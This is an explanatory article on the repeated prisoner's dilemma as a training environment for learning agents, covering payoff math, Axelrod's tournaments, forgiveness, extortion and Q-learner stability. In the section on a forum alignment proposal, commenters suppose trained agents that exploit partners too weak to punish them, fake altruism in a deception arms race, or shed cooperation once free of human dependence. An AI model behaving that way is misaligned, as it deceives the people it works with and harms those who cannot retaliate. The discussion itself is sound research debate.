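# Can a repeated prisoner's dilemma with reputation and retaliation teach learning agents to cooperate?

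## The repeated prisoner's dilemma as a training environment

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later named it with a story in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and promise each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other.

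When the same two players meet repeatedly, one who betrays the other may face retaliation later, so cooperation can become the selfish choice. This suggests that artificial agents might learn to cooperate by training in an environment where betrayal has consequences. Whether this could work depends on the payoffs, how long the players expect to keep meeting, and how the agents learn.

### A single round

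The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the table, your payoff comes first and your partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. A defector gets T (temptation, here 5) if the partner cooperates and P (punishment, 1) if the partner defects. A cooperator gets R (reward, 3) if the partner cooperates and S (the sucker's payoff, 0) if the partner defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

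Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects, so it is the better choice either way. Your partner can reason the same way, so you both end up with 1 when you could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. The repeated game usually also requires that 2R exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), because otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily.

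In a simpler version, the donation game, each player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b greater than c. Then T is b, R is b − c, P is 0 and S is −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Cooperating in the donation game lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it lowers it by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. Because of this difference, a result about one game need not hold for the other.

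### What repetition changes

The discount factor δ is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also represent the chance that the game continues for another round, in which case a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

Now suppose your partner plays grim trigger: it cooperates until your first defection and then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you earn R every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If you defect now, you collect T once, and from then on the best you can get is P per round, so the total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

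R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, where steady cooperation and betrayal are both worth 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and betrayal about 5.4. In the donation game, the condition simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the condition, because the future looks the same from every round in which both have cooperated so far. The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to defection, neither can gain by switching back alone.

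The end of the game must stay uncertain. If both players know that round 100 is the last, no punishment can follow it, so both defect there. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. People in experiments often cooperate anyway, but agents that train in matches of fixed length and can see the round number have a reason to defect near the end. A random stopping rule removes that reason. Many learning algorithms also have their own discount factor, which multiplies with the probability that the game continues. A learner with a discount factor of 0.7, in a game that continues with probability 0.7, weighs the next round at 0.49, which is just too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation.

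Grim trigger is one of many rules that support cooperation, and many other rules support different outcomes. Since the 1950s, game theorists have proved a family of results known as the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than they could secure alone (here 1 per round) is the outcome of some equilibrium. Full cooperation, which gives each player 3, is one such outcome. Another is an arrangement in which one player defects every second round while the other always cooperates. The first then averages 4 and the second 1.5. Because 1.5 is still more than 1, the threat of permanent defection keeps the exploited player cooperating once the discount factor δ reaches about 0.85. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor.

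Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely. Two perfectly rational players could settle on mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or an outcome that favors one of them, and the theory does not predict which. For artificial agents, the learning process determines the outcome.

### What a learning agent is

A learning agent here is a program that plays the game and shifts its behaviour toward whatever earned more. This is reinforcement learning, and most work on repeated dilemmas uses one of two kinds.

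Q-learning keeps a table. The rows are situations, the columns are actions, and each entry estimates how much the agent will earn from now on if it takes that action in that situation. When an agent remembers only the last round there are four situations (both cooperated, both defected, and the two mixed cases), so the table has eight entries. After each move the agent corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

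Here s is the situation, a the action, r the payoff just earned, s′ the new situation and α the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. Suppose both players cooperated last round and the entry for defecting in that situation is 10. The agent defects, earns 5 and reaches a situation whose best entry is also 10. With δ at 0.9, this experience gives a value of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and with α at 0.1 the entry rises from 10 to 10.4, so defection now looks slightly better. If the partner retaliates over the following rounds, the entries for those later situations fall, and repeated updates gradually lower the entry for the first defection too.

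An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out whether the other action was better. Learning agents therefore explore, for instance by choosing at random in a small share of rounds. An agent's partner can't tell an exploratory defection from a deliberate one, so exploration causes occasional apparent betrayals throughout the game.

Policy gradient methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of learning a table of values. The behaviour is a set of numbers, such as the probability of cooperating in each of the four situations, and after a batch of games the agent moves every number a small step in the direction that raises its own expected payoff. That payoff also depends on the partner's behaviour, which changes as the partner learns. In the simplest case the agent has no memory and a single number, its probability p of cooperating, against a partner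 who cooperates with probability q. With the standard payoffs its expected payoff per round is 1 + 4q − p − pq, and the slope in p is −(1 + q). The slope is negative for every q, so the agent lowers p until it always defects, whatever its partner does. The slope can become positive only if the partner's future moves depend on the agent's present ones, so the environment has to provide at least some memory of past play.

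Designers often train an agent in self-play, against copies of itself. Even then, ordinary learning rules treat the copy as part of a fixed environment. Agents that learn this way are called independent learners. Early in training they all play more or less at random, so their behaviour doesn't depend on how others treated them. Against a partner that tosses a coin each round, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so the agents first learn to defect. Retaliation could change that, but an agent benefits from retaliating only if its partner responds to it, so hardly any agents retaliate early on.

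### A proposal to use such a world for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue aims that its makers would endorse. On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the user ozb suggested tackling it with an environment of roughly this kind, and posted the same text on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, under the title *half baked alignment idea*. A follow-up post added detail to the design. The exchange probably dates from the spring of 2023, since one commenter mentions an open letter, most likely the call to pause giant AI experiments that LessWrong (2023) lists under 29 March. The posts are a sketch, with no code or trial run, and ozb admitted to having read little of the literature. They are still useful because they combine in one design most of the ingredients that researchers have studied separately.

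The agents survive by finding food. Food is plentiful, there is little to fight over, and the best food takes several agents to secure, as in hunting big game. In a comment, ozb suggested implementing this requirement with votes, or with tokens that every agent receives at a fixed rate and must pool. The follow-up calls the intended disposition "tit-for-tat with cooperation bias", meaning that agents treat others as they are treated but lean toward kindness. In the payoff table, generous returns to joint effort raise R. Increasing it from 3 to 4 with the other payoffs unchanged lowers the grim-trigger threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, so even fairly impatient agents have reason to cooperate. If R exceeds 5, however, agents no longer gain by betraying a cooperator. The remaining problem is trust, since each player wants to cooperate provided the other does. An agent trained in that environment never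 encounters a case in which betrayal pays.

Some agents in this world are "copyable", meaning that they return after death with their memory. In the follow-up, they may also return with a grudge and a more capable language model. The other agents cannot return, but they can have children and teach them the grudge. Killing a partner therefore doesn't rule out retaliation. In an ordinary repeated game, the most profitable betrayal is one that removes the partner, since a dead partner can't punish anyone. Mortality also makes future meetings count for less. If a learner's discount factor is 0.8 and its partner dies with probability 0.4 each round, the next meeting has a weight of only 0.48, but if the dead return at once and remember, the weight is 0.8 again.

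The agents also differ widely in intelligence, and each can expect to meet one much smarter than itself. The hope is that they will respect weaker agents because they want stronger ones to respect them. Weak agents can also band together against a strong one. ozb wanted training to include cases where one agent is the smartest for a while, until a smarter one arrives and treats it according to how it treated weaker agents. The newcomer needs to know what happened before it arrived. Retaliation within a pair cannot provide that knowledge, so this part of the design depends on reputation, which the two-player game lacks.

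In the follow-up's design, a learning component called the "conscience" sets the goals and uses a language model as a source of intelligence. One reader on the EA Forum compared the scheme to the "simbox", an existing idea for raising AI systems in a simulated world. ozb agreed that the two overlap but said the scheme differs in using game theory to design the rewards.

### What the commenters objected to

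The most fundamental objection is that a trained agent might cooperate except with those too weak or too stupid to punish it. A commenter on *half baked alignment idea* recalled that in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated game, tit-for-tat did well, but so did programs that mostly played tit-for-tat and defected when they could get away with it.

The arithmetic of the repeated game supports this worry. Suppose your partner notices a defection only with probability q, and responds with permanent defection when it does. Cooperating is then the better choice if qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), and the right-hand side is 1 for the standard payoffs. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough to sustain cooperation. But an agent that can tell its partners apart will apply the condition to each of them separately, and will defect against those that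 catch it less than one time in nine. A more intelligent agent will sort its partners more accurately. The design includes coalitions of weaker agents and the possibility of later being judged by a stronger stranger, both of which raise q. But neither raises it enough in every case, and a clever agent has a strong incentive to look for the exceptions.

Cooperation in the world is also rarely a binary choice, since an agent can make a token effort or work at looking helpful. ozb granted that the environment would hold no objective measure of cooperation, so each agent would have to convince the others by its behaviour. A commenter asked whether this would start an arms race in deception. ozb replied that it would, "just like for humans", but that agents who escape the race do better still, and that "genuine altruism is computationally hard to fake". The outcome depends on that last claim.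 If faking altruism is harder than practising it, selection favours real altruism. If faking is easier, the environment trains skilled deceivers who are suspicious of everyone, which is the outcome the commenter expected. In the discussion of the follow-up, a reader predicted a steady state with a stable number of rogues, similar to criminals in human societies. ozb accepted the prediction and claimed only that this equilibrium could be better in expectation than any other plausible one.

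Cooperation learned in the game may also fail to carry over to the real world. An agent that keeps learning after training may discover that it can do without human cooperation, and unlearn the lesson. ozb proposed freezing the conscience and letting only the rest of the system update. The commenter accepted this as a partial answer, but doubted that goals learned from gathering virtual food would mean anything coherent in real life. Freezing prevents unlearning, but it doesn't affect what the conscience does in a situation it never met in training. The commenter gave the example of agents raised with high rewards for cooperation and little competition for resources, then moved to a place with low rewards for cooperation and a lot of competition.

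ozb raised the matter of humans unprompted, writing that good treatment of other agents might not transfer to them. The remedies were to give agents random visible traits unrelated to their conduct, so that they learn to ignore appearances, and to subtract reward from every agent whenever a non-copyable one, the stand-in for a human, comes to harm or dies. A reader of the follow-up replied that a very large penalty would make the other rules redundant, while a moderate one would leave each agent weighing a private gain against a shared loss, and so bring back the prisoner's dilemma. The penalty was meant for killing alone, ozb answered, and the general bias toward cooperation would take care of lesser harms. The reader then asked how refraining from harm follows from cooperating, and how grudges work for harm short of killing. The thread ends there.

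Some of the smaller objections held up. One was that an agent might build many simple, obedient agents to vote on its side, which ozb called a legitimate point. Another was that an agent might mistake a friendly pat on the back for an attack and retaliate against someone innocent.

### Three tests

These disputes mix up questions that evidence can settle separately, and each calls for its own test.

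Cooperation emerges if agents that don't cooperate at the start learn to do so. The relevant measures are how often this happens over many runs and whether the cooperation is conditional, since agents that cooperate with everyone score well together but lose to the first defector they meet.

Cooperation counts as persistent if it survives further learning, exploratory moves, mistakes, and newcomers who play differently. A population can cooperate for a long time before it shifts to defection, so an experimenter who stops the run before the shift will wrongly report a success.

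Cooperation carries over if agents still cooperate, and still withhold cooperation where they should, with new partners and under different payoffs or rules, including when nobody can punish them. This is the most important requirement for the forum proposal, because its agents are meant to leave the game and live among people.

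## How tit-for-tat, grudges and forgiveness play out

It helps to know how well strategies work when both players keep to them before looking at which ones agents learn. Most of the famous ones are memory-one strategies, which set the chance of cooperating based only on both players' moves in the last round. An opening move and four probabilities, one for each possible pair of moves, describe such a strategy completely.

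### Five strategies

Each number below is the chance that you cooperate next round, given what happened in the last one.

| Strategy | First move | Both cooperated | You cooperated, partner defected | You defected, partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 1 | q | 1 | q |
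| Grim trigger | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, regardless of its own. Generous tit-for-tat also forgives a defection with probability q, for example one time in three. Grim trigger cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation, so a single defection by either player ends its cooperation for good. It differs from tit-for-tat only when it defected last round and its partner cooperated, where tit-for-tat would go back to cooperating and grim trigger keeps defecting. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It differs from grim trigger only after mutual defection, when it tries cooperating again.

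The four strategies that open with cooperation get on perfectly with each other. Any two of them cooperate in every round, and over six rounds each player collects 18. They differ only once somebody defects. Six rounds against a partner that always defects look like this (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Your strategy | Your moves | Your payoffs | Your total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
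| Always defect | D D D D D D | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | C D D D D D | 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Pavlov | C D C D C D | 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 3 | 18 |

Tit-for-tat loses this match 5 to 10, but the defector would have earned 18 by cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat with q at one third averages 3.3 against the defector's 16.7, so the defector still earns less than it would by cooperating, but only by 1.3 points.

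Pavlov has a more serious problem because it punishes a betrayal with only one round of mutual defection, which is too little with these payoffs. Betrayal and punishment together earn the defector 5 + 1, exactly what it would have earned from two rounds of cooperation (3 + 3). Since the defector gets the larger payoff first, any discounting makes defection the better choice. Pavlov does better where cooperation is more productive. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that in the donation game, Pavlov can maintain cooperation only if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c.

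### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated game. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and the program with the highest average payoff won. The first tournament drew 14 entries. Its matches lasted 200 rounds, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, and Axelrod ran the whole contest five times to make the scores more reliable. The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematician Anatol Rapoport.

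Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. Tit-for-tat won again, in a field of 63 strategies. The players did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan a defection for the final round.

Axelrod drew a list of properties that make a strategy successful from these results. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives five. A successful strategy is nice, so it never defects first. It is provocable, so it answers a defection promptly. It is forgiving, so it returns to cooperation once the partner does. It is not envious, so it doesn't try to outscore its partner. It is also simple, a property that other accounts call clarity. Simplicity helps because a player who recognises tit-for-tat can see that the best reply is to cooperate.

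The advice against envy follows from the scoring. Tit-for-tat can't beat its partner in a match because it defects only after its partner has, so it either draws or finishes slightly behind. Harper, Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never won a match (*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2017). Over a very long game, it gives both players the same average payoff whatever the partner does (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, 2025). When a partner finds a way to earn more, tit-for-tat therefore earns more too. This means it can do well in a tournament scored by average payoff, provided enough of the other strategies respond to it.

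### Rerunning the second tournament

The code that ran Axelrod's second tournament is lost, but the entries survive in Fortran. Knight and colleagues got them working again with as few changes as possible and ran the tournament 25,000 times, using Axelrod's payoffs and match lengths. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen that originally came third won about 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

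The programs also cooperated unusually often, in 75% of their moves on average. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first time, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. To see how much this helped tit-for-tat, Knight and colleagues added up to four newcomers from a pool of 209 other strategies, covering nearly 79 million combinations. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of these contests, depending on the number of newcomers, so it is hard to beat while most of the field consists of the original entries.

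Then they put all 272 strategies into one tournament. The best of Axelrod's original entrants was now Borufsen's program, which ranked only 16th. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but has ways to break out of both mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks how often its partner has cooperated, and starts defecting if the partner looks random or hostile. In *A new preprint*, a post announcing the work, Knight called it a mistake to generalise from Axelrod's tournament.

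Automated training produced eleven of the fifteen strategies that ranked above Borufsen's. The winner is a 64-entry table that lists a move for each combination of the partner's first two moves and both players' last two. Harper and colleagues produced such tables with an evolutionary algorithm. They scored 40 candidates by their average payoff against a large collection of opponents, kept the best ten, created variants of them, and repeated this for 500 generations. The procedure did not reward cooperation as such, but the resulting strategies never defect first and cooperate steadily with strong opponents.

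The trained strategies are less kind to weak opponents. The same team trained a memory-one strategy whose four numbers, in the order of the table above, are 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12. It forgives about half of its partner's defections, but if it has defected and the partner cooperates anyway, it always defects again. One of the forum's commenters feared something close to this, an agent that respects only those who can hit back. Harper and colleagues suspected that the training opponents, several of which retaliate harshly, had kept the trained strategies from becoming more exploitative. Those opponents also followed fixed rules, so the result doesn't show what happens when both sides are learning.

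The trained strategies fit a revised list of useful properties better than they fit Axelrod's. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, varying the match length and the frequency of errors. No strategy did well under all conditions. They advise players to be a little envious, to be nice if errors are rare or matches are long, to retaliate readily in short matches, to be more generous when errors are common, to feel free to be clever, and to cooperate about as much as the rest of the field.

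The older advice to be nice and to retaliate still holds up, but the case for generosity is weaker than that advice suggests. In all four types of tournament, strategies that were more likely to cooperate after a betrayal tended to rank worse. Errors reduced this penalty but did not remove it. These findings all depend on which strategies people contributed to the library, so an agent trained in a different population could need to behave differently.

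### What a single mistake does

So far, every defection was deliberate, but learning agents also defect by accident whenever they explore, and other systems make mistakes too. Suppose you and your partner use the same strategy and have cooperated for two rounds, but you defect by mistake in round 3. In each pair of letters below, your move comes first.

| Both players use | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
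|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D C | C D | D C | C D | D C |
| Grim trigger | D C | D D | D D | D D | D D |
| Pavlov | D C | D D | C C | C C | C C |

After one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake. Each alternates between earning 5 and 0, which averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. The second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may start a run of mutual defection that lasts until the third.

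The donation game gives the long-run result exactly. Tit-for-tat and its generous version are reactive strategies, which means that they respond only to the partner's last move. Let p be the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and q the chance after the partner defects. If two players share the same p and q, and each cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, then x must satisfy x = px + q(1 − x), which gives

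x = q/(1 − p + q).

If each player makes the wrong move with a small probability ε, tit-for-tat's p becomes 1 − ε and its q becomes ε, so x = ε/(2ε) = 1/2. Two tit-for-tat players therefore cooperate half the time in the long run, and a lower error rate only delays the decline. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they average 2.25 per round, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

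Tit-for-tat players can recover from mistakes if they sometimes forgive a defection. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) set the benefit of cooperation at 1, its cost at 0.5 and the error rate at 0.001. Their generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 0.999 after cooperation and 0.499 after defection. Two such players cooperate in about 99.8% of rounds and each earn 0.499 per round, compared with 0.25 for each of two ordinary tit-for-tat players under the same conditions. Because each player forgives about half of its partner's defections, a mistake leads on average to one further defection before the pair recovers.

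Two Pavlov players return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. If you defect by mistake, you earn 5, so you defect again. Your partner earned 0 and switches to defection. You both earn 1 in that round, so you both switch back to cooperation. Each mistake causes two further defections, so with the same error rate two Pavlov players cooperate about 99.7% of the time. But Pavlov also exploits a partner who never retaliates. After one accidental defection, it keeps defecting and earns 5 per round until another accident occurs.

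In the memory-one version of grim trigger, a pair that has stopped cooperating starts again only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round. At an error rate of 0.001, this happens about once in a million rounds. In the long run, each player cooperates in about 0.15% of rounds, mostly by mistake. If the players remember the whole match, they never return to cooperation.

A short experiment can end before grim-trigger players make the mistake that would stop them cooperating. At an error rate of 0.001 per move, two such players get through a 200-round match without a mistake about 67% of the time, and so appear to cooperate reliably. At an error rate of 0.01, fewer than 2% of matches are free of mistakes. To test whether cooperation persists, an experimenter needs matches long enough for several mistakes, or has to introduce mistakes on purpose.

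Errors also change the tournament rankings. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's field with one move in a hundred flipped, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program came tenth, and tit-for-tat finished below it. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, less than the average. They fairly note that many of the original entrants would have written error correction into their programs if the rules had mentioned errors. In the field of 272, the best of the original entries rises when errors are added, to fifth place at an error rate of 1% and third at 5%. Some of the original programs were too elaborate for the contest they entered but are well suited to one with errors.

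### How much forgiveness is too much

Generosity repairs mistakes well, but how generous a player can safely be depends on how much a partner can gain by exploiting it.

In the donation game, defecting once saves you the cost c. A partner playing generous tit-for-tat would have cooperated next round for certain and now does so only with probability q, so you expect to lose (1 − q)b. If the players are very patient, cooperating is worthwhile as long as (1 − q)b is at least c, that is, as long as

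q ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the limit is q = 0.5. At q = 0.3, a partner who always defects earns 0.3 per round, while one who always cooperates earns 0.5. At the limit, both earn 0.5, so the partner has no reason to prefer either strategy. At q = 0.8, the defector earns 0.8 per round and the forgiving player loses an average of 0.4. Wolfe and Plotkin write that beyond the limit, an agent can defect and probably escape punishment, and if it is punished, its partner's forgiveness soon restores cooperation. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to its payoffs will then cooperate less.

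The limit on forgiveness is lower for less patient partners. With a discount factor δ, it becomes 1 − c/(δb), which for δ = 0.9 is 0.44 instead of 0.5. Errors also lower it slightly, which is why Wolfe and Plotkin's strategy cooperates with probability 0.499 after a defection. It makes sense to stay well below the limit, because at the limit the partner gains nothing by cooperating.

The answer is different with the standard payoffs, because a brief defection is more tempting than a permanent one. If your partner forgives with probability q, permanent defection earns you an average of 1 + 4q per round, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only when q is above one half. But if you defect once and then return to cooperating, you earn 5 now and an average of 3q next round, compared with 6 for cooperating twice. Defecting once is better when q exceeds one third, so that is the limit on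 forgiveness, even for very patient players. A version of generous tit-for-tat with q at 0.33 came third, one place ahead of tit-for-tat, when Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's entries with those of a later tournament.

The randomness of generous tit-for-tat's forgiveness also matters, because a partner can't predict which defections will go unpunished. Tit-for-two-tats, by contrast, retaliates only after two defections in a row. A single mistake does no lasting harm, but a partner who works out the rule can defect every second round without ever provoking a response.

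### Why grudges are a poor default

Retaliation has to discourage betrayal and let the players recover from accidents, and these aims conflict. The next table uses the standard payoffs. Its middle column gives the minimum discount factor at which steady cooperation is a partner's best reply. The last column gives the long-run share of cooperative moves between two players with the same strategy and an error rate of 0.001.

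| Strategy | Discount factor needed | Cooperation with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.50 | 0.15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 50% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1 | 0.74 | 99.0% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | close to 1 | 99.7% |
| Pavlov | close to 1 | 99.7% |

Grim trigger deters the widest range of partners, including quite impatient ones, but it recovers worst after a defection. Tit-for-tat needs a more patient partner, because one who defects once and then accepts the punishment loses less than one who defects forever. The most useful row is q = 0.1, where forgiving one defection in ten raises long-run cooperation from 50% to 99%, while the discount factor needed rises only from 0.67 to 0.74. Forgiving more often adds very little cooperation and removes most of the remaining deterrence.

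In a tournament with a 5% error rate, Harper and colleagues found that grim trigger won about 156 of its 175 matches but was not among the fifteen highest scorers. It usually finished ahead of its partner because both were earning very little. "Spiteful" tit-for-tat, which defects forever only after two defections in a row, did better, finishing ninth, because most errors are isolated.

Permanent grudges do work well in some settings. Glynatsi and colleagues found grim trigger among the ten best strategies when matches could end at any time and were therefore often short. A grudge destroys less future cooperation when the match is short.

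In the forum proposal, by contrast, agents live together for a long time and their grudges can outlast death. One misread gesture, like the friendly pat on the back that a commenter imagined, could start a feud that outlives everyone who was there, so the design needs some way for grudges to end.

### Extortion

The strategies above use retaliation to support equal cooperation, but retaliation can also support very unequal cooperation. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, a class of memory-one strategies that let one player enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. Extortion strategies, which belong to this class, ensure that the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff P is a fixed multiple of the partner's gain.

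*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives an example in which the multiple is 3. In the order of the first table, the chances of cooperating are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. They come from a simple calculation. For each outcome, take the extortioner's payoff minus 1, subtract three times the partner's payoff minus 1, and divide by 26:

- After mutual cooperation, the result is (2 − 3 × 2)/26 = −4/26.
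- If only the extortioner cooperated, it is (−1 − 3 × 4)/26 = −1/2.
- If only the partner cooperated, it is (4 + 3 × 1)/26 = 7/26.
- After mutual defection, it is 0.

A negative result is the chance of switching from cooperation to defection, and a positive one is the chance of switching back. Over a long game, a player must switch in each direction equally often, give or take one, so the results average out to zero. The extortioner's average gain must therefore equal three times the partner's. This argument assumes nothing about the partner's strategy, so the partner can't change the ratio by playing differently.

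The partner's choices determine the size of the gains that the two players share. If it always defects, both players end up with 1 per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 41/11, about 3.73, while the partner averages 21/11, about 1.91. Compared with 1 per round, the extortioner gains 2.73 and the partner gains 0.91. A partner that cares only about its own payoff will therefore cooperate in every round, although it earns far less than the 3 that mutual cooperation would bring.

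Tit-for-tat guarantees equal payoffs and an extortioner enforces unequal gains, so both conditions hold only when each player earns 1. Two extortioners also end up earning 1 each. This explains why extortion does well in single matches and badly in tournaments. In the error-free tournament that Harper and colleagues ran, one extortion strategy won about 151 of 175 matches, but none of the top scorers was among the fifteen strategies with the most wins. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that extortioners fail because they try to exploit everyone and can't return to mutual cooperation when they meet a strong opponent.

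People also seem to resist extortion, at least some of the time. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which human players cooperated with extortionate programs only half as often as with generous ones, so the generous programs earned more. The 2015 paper's conclusion, given in its title, is the opposite, so the question is open for humans.

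The danger is clearer for artificial agents that only follow their payoffs. An agent facing an extortioner can learn to cooperate in every round, and an experimenter who records only how often it cooperates would count that as a complete success, even though the agent earns 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73.

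## What agents that learn action values converge to

The strategies compared so far stayed fixed for the whole match. A Q-learner, which keeps a table of estimated values, has to find its strategy by playing, usually while its partner's strategy is changing too. The strategies it can find depend first of all on how much it remembers.

### Learners without memory

A Q-learner with no memory of past rounds is always in the same state, so its table has only two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It can't retaliate, because it has no record of what its partner did. Two such learners can still end up cooperating, but not because of the threat of retaliation.

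With the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, two learners that both start with values of 15 for defecting and 12 for cooperating will defect at first. Each earns 1 per round, so the value of defecting falls toward 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Once it drops below 12, both switch to cooperating and earn 3 per round, and the value of cooperating climbs toward 30. The value of defecting stays below 12 because each learner updates only the value of the move it just made. Both keep cooperating because neither is still testing defection.

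Exploration undermines this. A learner that tries defecting earns 5 and then returns to the same situation, so it values defecting at 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, compared with 30 for cooperating. After enough such trials, it prefers to defect. Its partner now earns 0 for cooperating and soon defects too. Both agents' estimated values for defecting then fall, and the pair may drift back to cooperation.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier analysis of this process by Banchio and Mantegazza, who averaged out the randomness. They found that always defecting is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. No equilibrium gives cooperating the higher value, but with some payoffs and exploration rates there is one in which cooperating and defecting have equal value and the learners cooperate part of the time.

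Whether these agents learn to cooperate depends heavily on the details of the learning rule. The OxTalks abstract for *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) describes a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to predict whether learners will cooperate or defect, provided they explore enough and eventually stop exploring. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that learners cooperate more when they update only the value of the move they made. A memoryless learner that also worked out what the other move would have earned would find in every round that defecting gives a higher payoff.

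### Which strategies are stable

A learner that remembers the last round can respond differently to a partner who cooperated and one who defected, so it can retaliate. For each of the four possible outcomes of that round, it learns a value for cooperating and a value for defecting, then chooses the move with the higher value. With two possible moves after each of four outcomes, it can learn any of sixteen rules.

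A rule is stable if a learner has no reason to change it when its partner uses the same rule. More exactly, once every entry has reached its correct value, the move that the rule prescribes must have the higher value in each situation. Bertrand and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Usui and Ueda, list only three stable rules: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Always defect is stable at any discount factor, and grim trigger is stable if the players are patient enough, for the reasons given in the first section.

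Tit-for-tat fails because a partner playing it responds only to your last move. If you cooperated last round, your partner will cooperate in the coming round, whether it cooperated or defected in the last one. Those two situations offer you the same future, so their entries must settle at the same values. But tit-for-tat requires you to cooperate in one and defect in the other, and a learner that picks the action with the highest entry can't do both.

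With the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating from here on is worth 30. Defecting starts alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, worth about 26 in total, so a learner stops retaliating. With a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and the alternation about 6.7, so the learner defects even after mutual cooperation. The two moves are equally good only when the discount factor is two thirds. Tit-for-tat can still discourage a partner from defecting, as the previous section showed, but punishing a defection is not in the punisher's interest.

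### The condition for Pavlov

Suppose both players use Pavlov and have just cooperated. If you cooperate, you earn R now and R next round. If you defect, you earn T now, both players defect next round and earn P, and then both return to cooperation. From the third round on, the two paths are identical, so cooperating is better when R + δR > T + δP, or

δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

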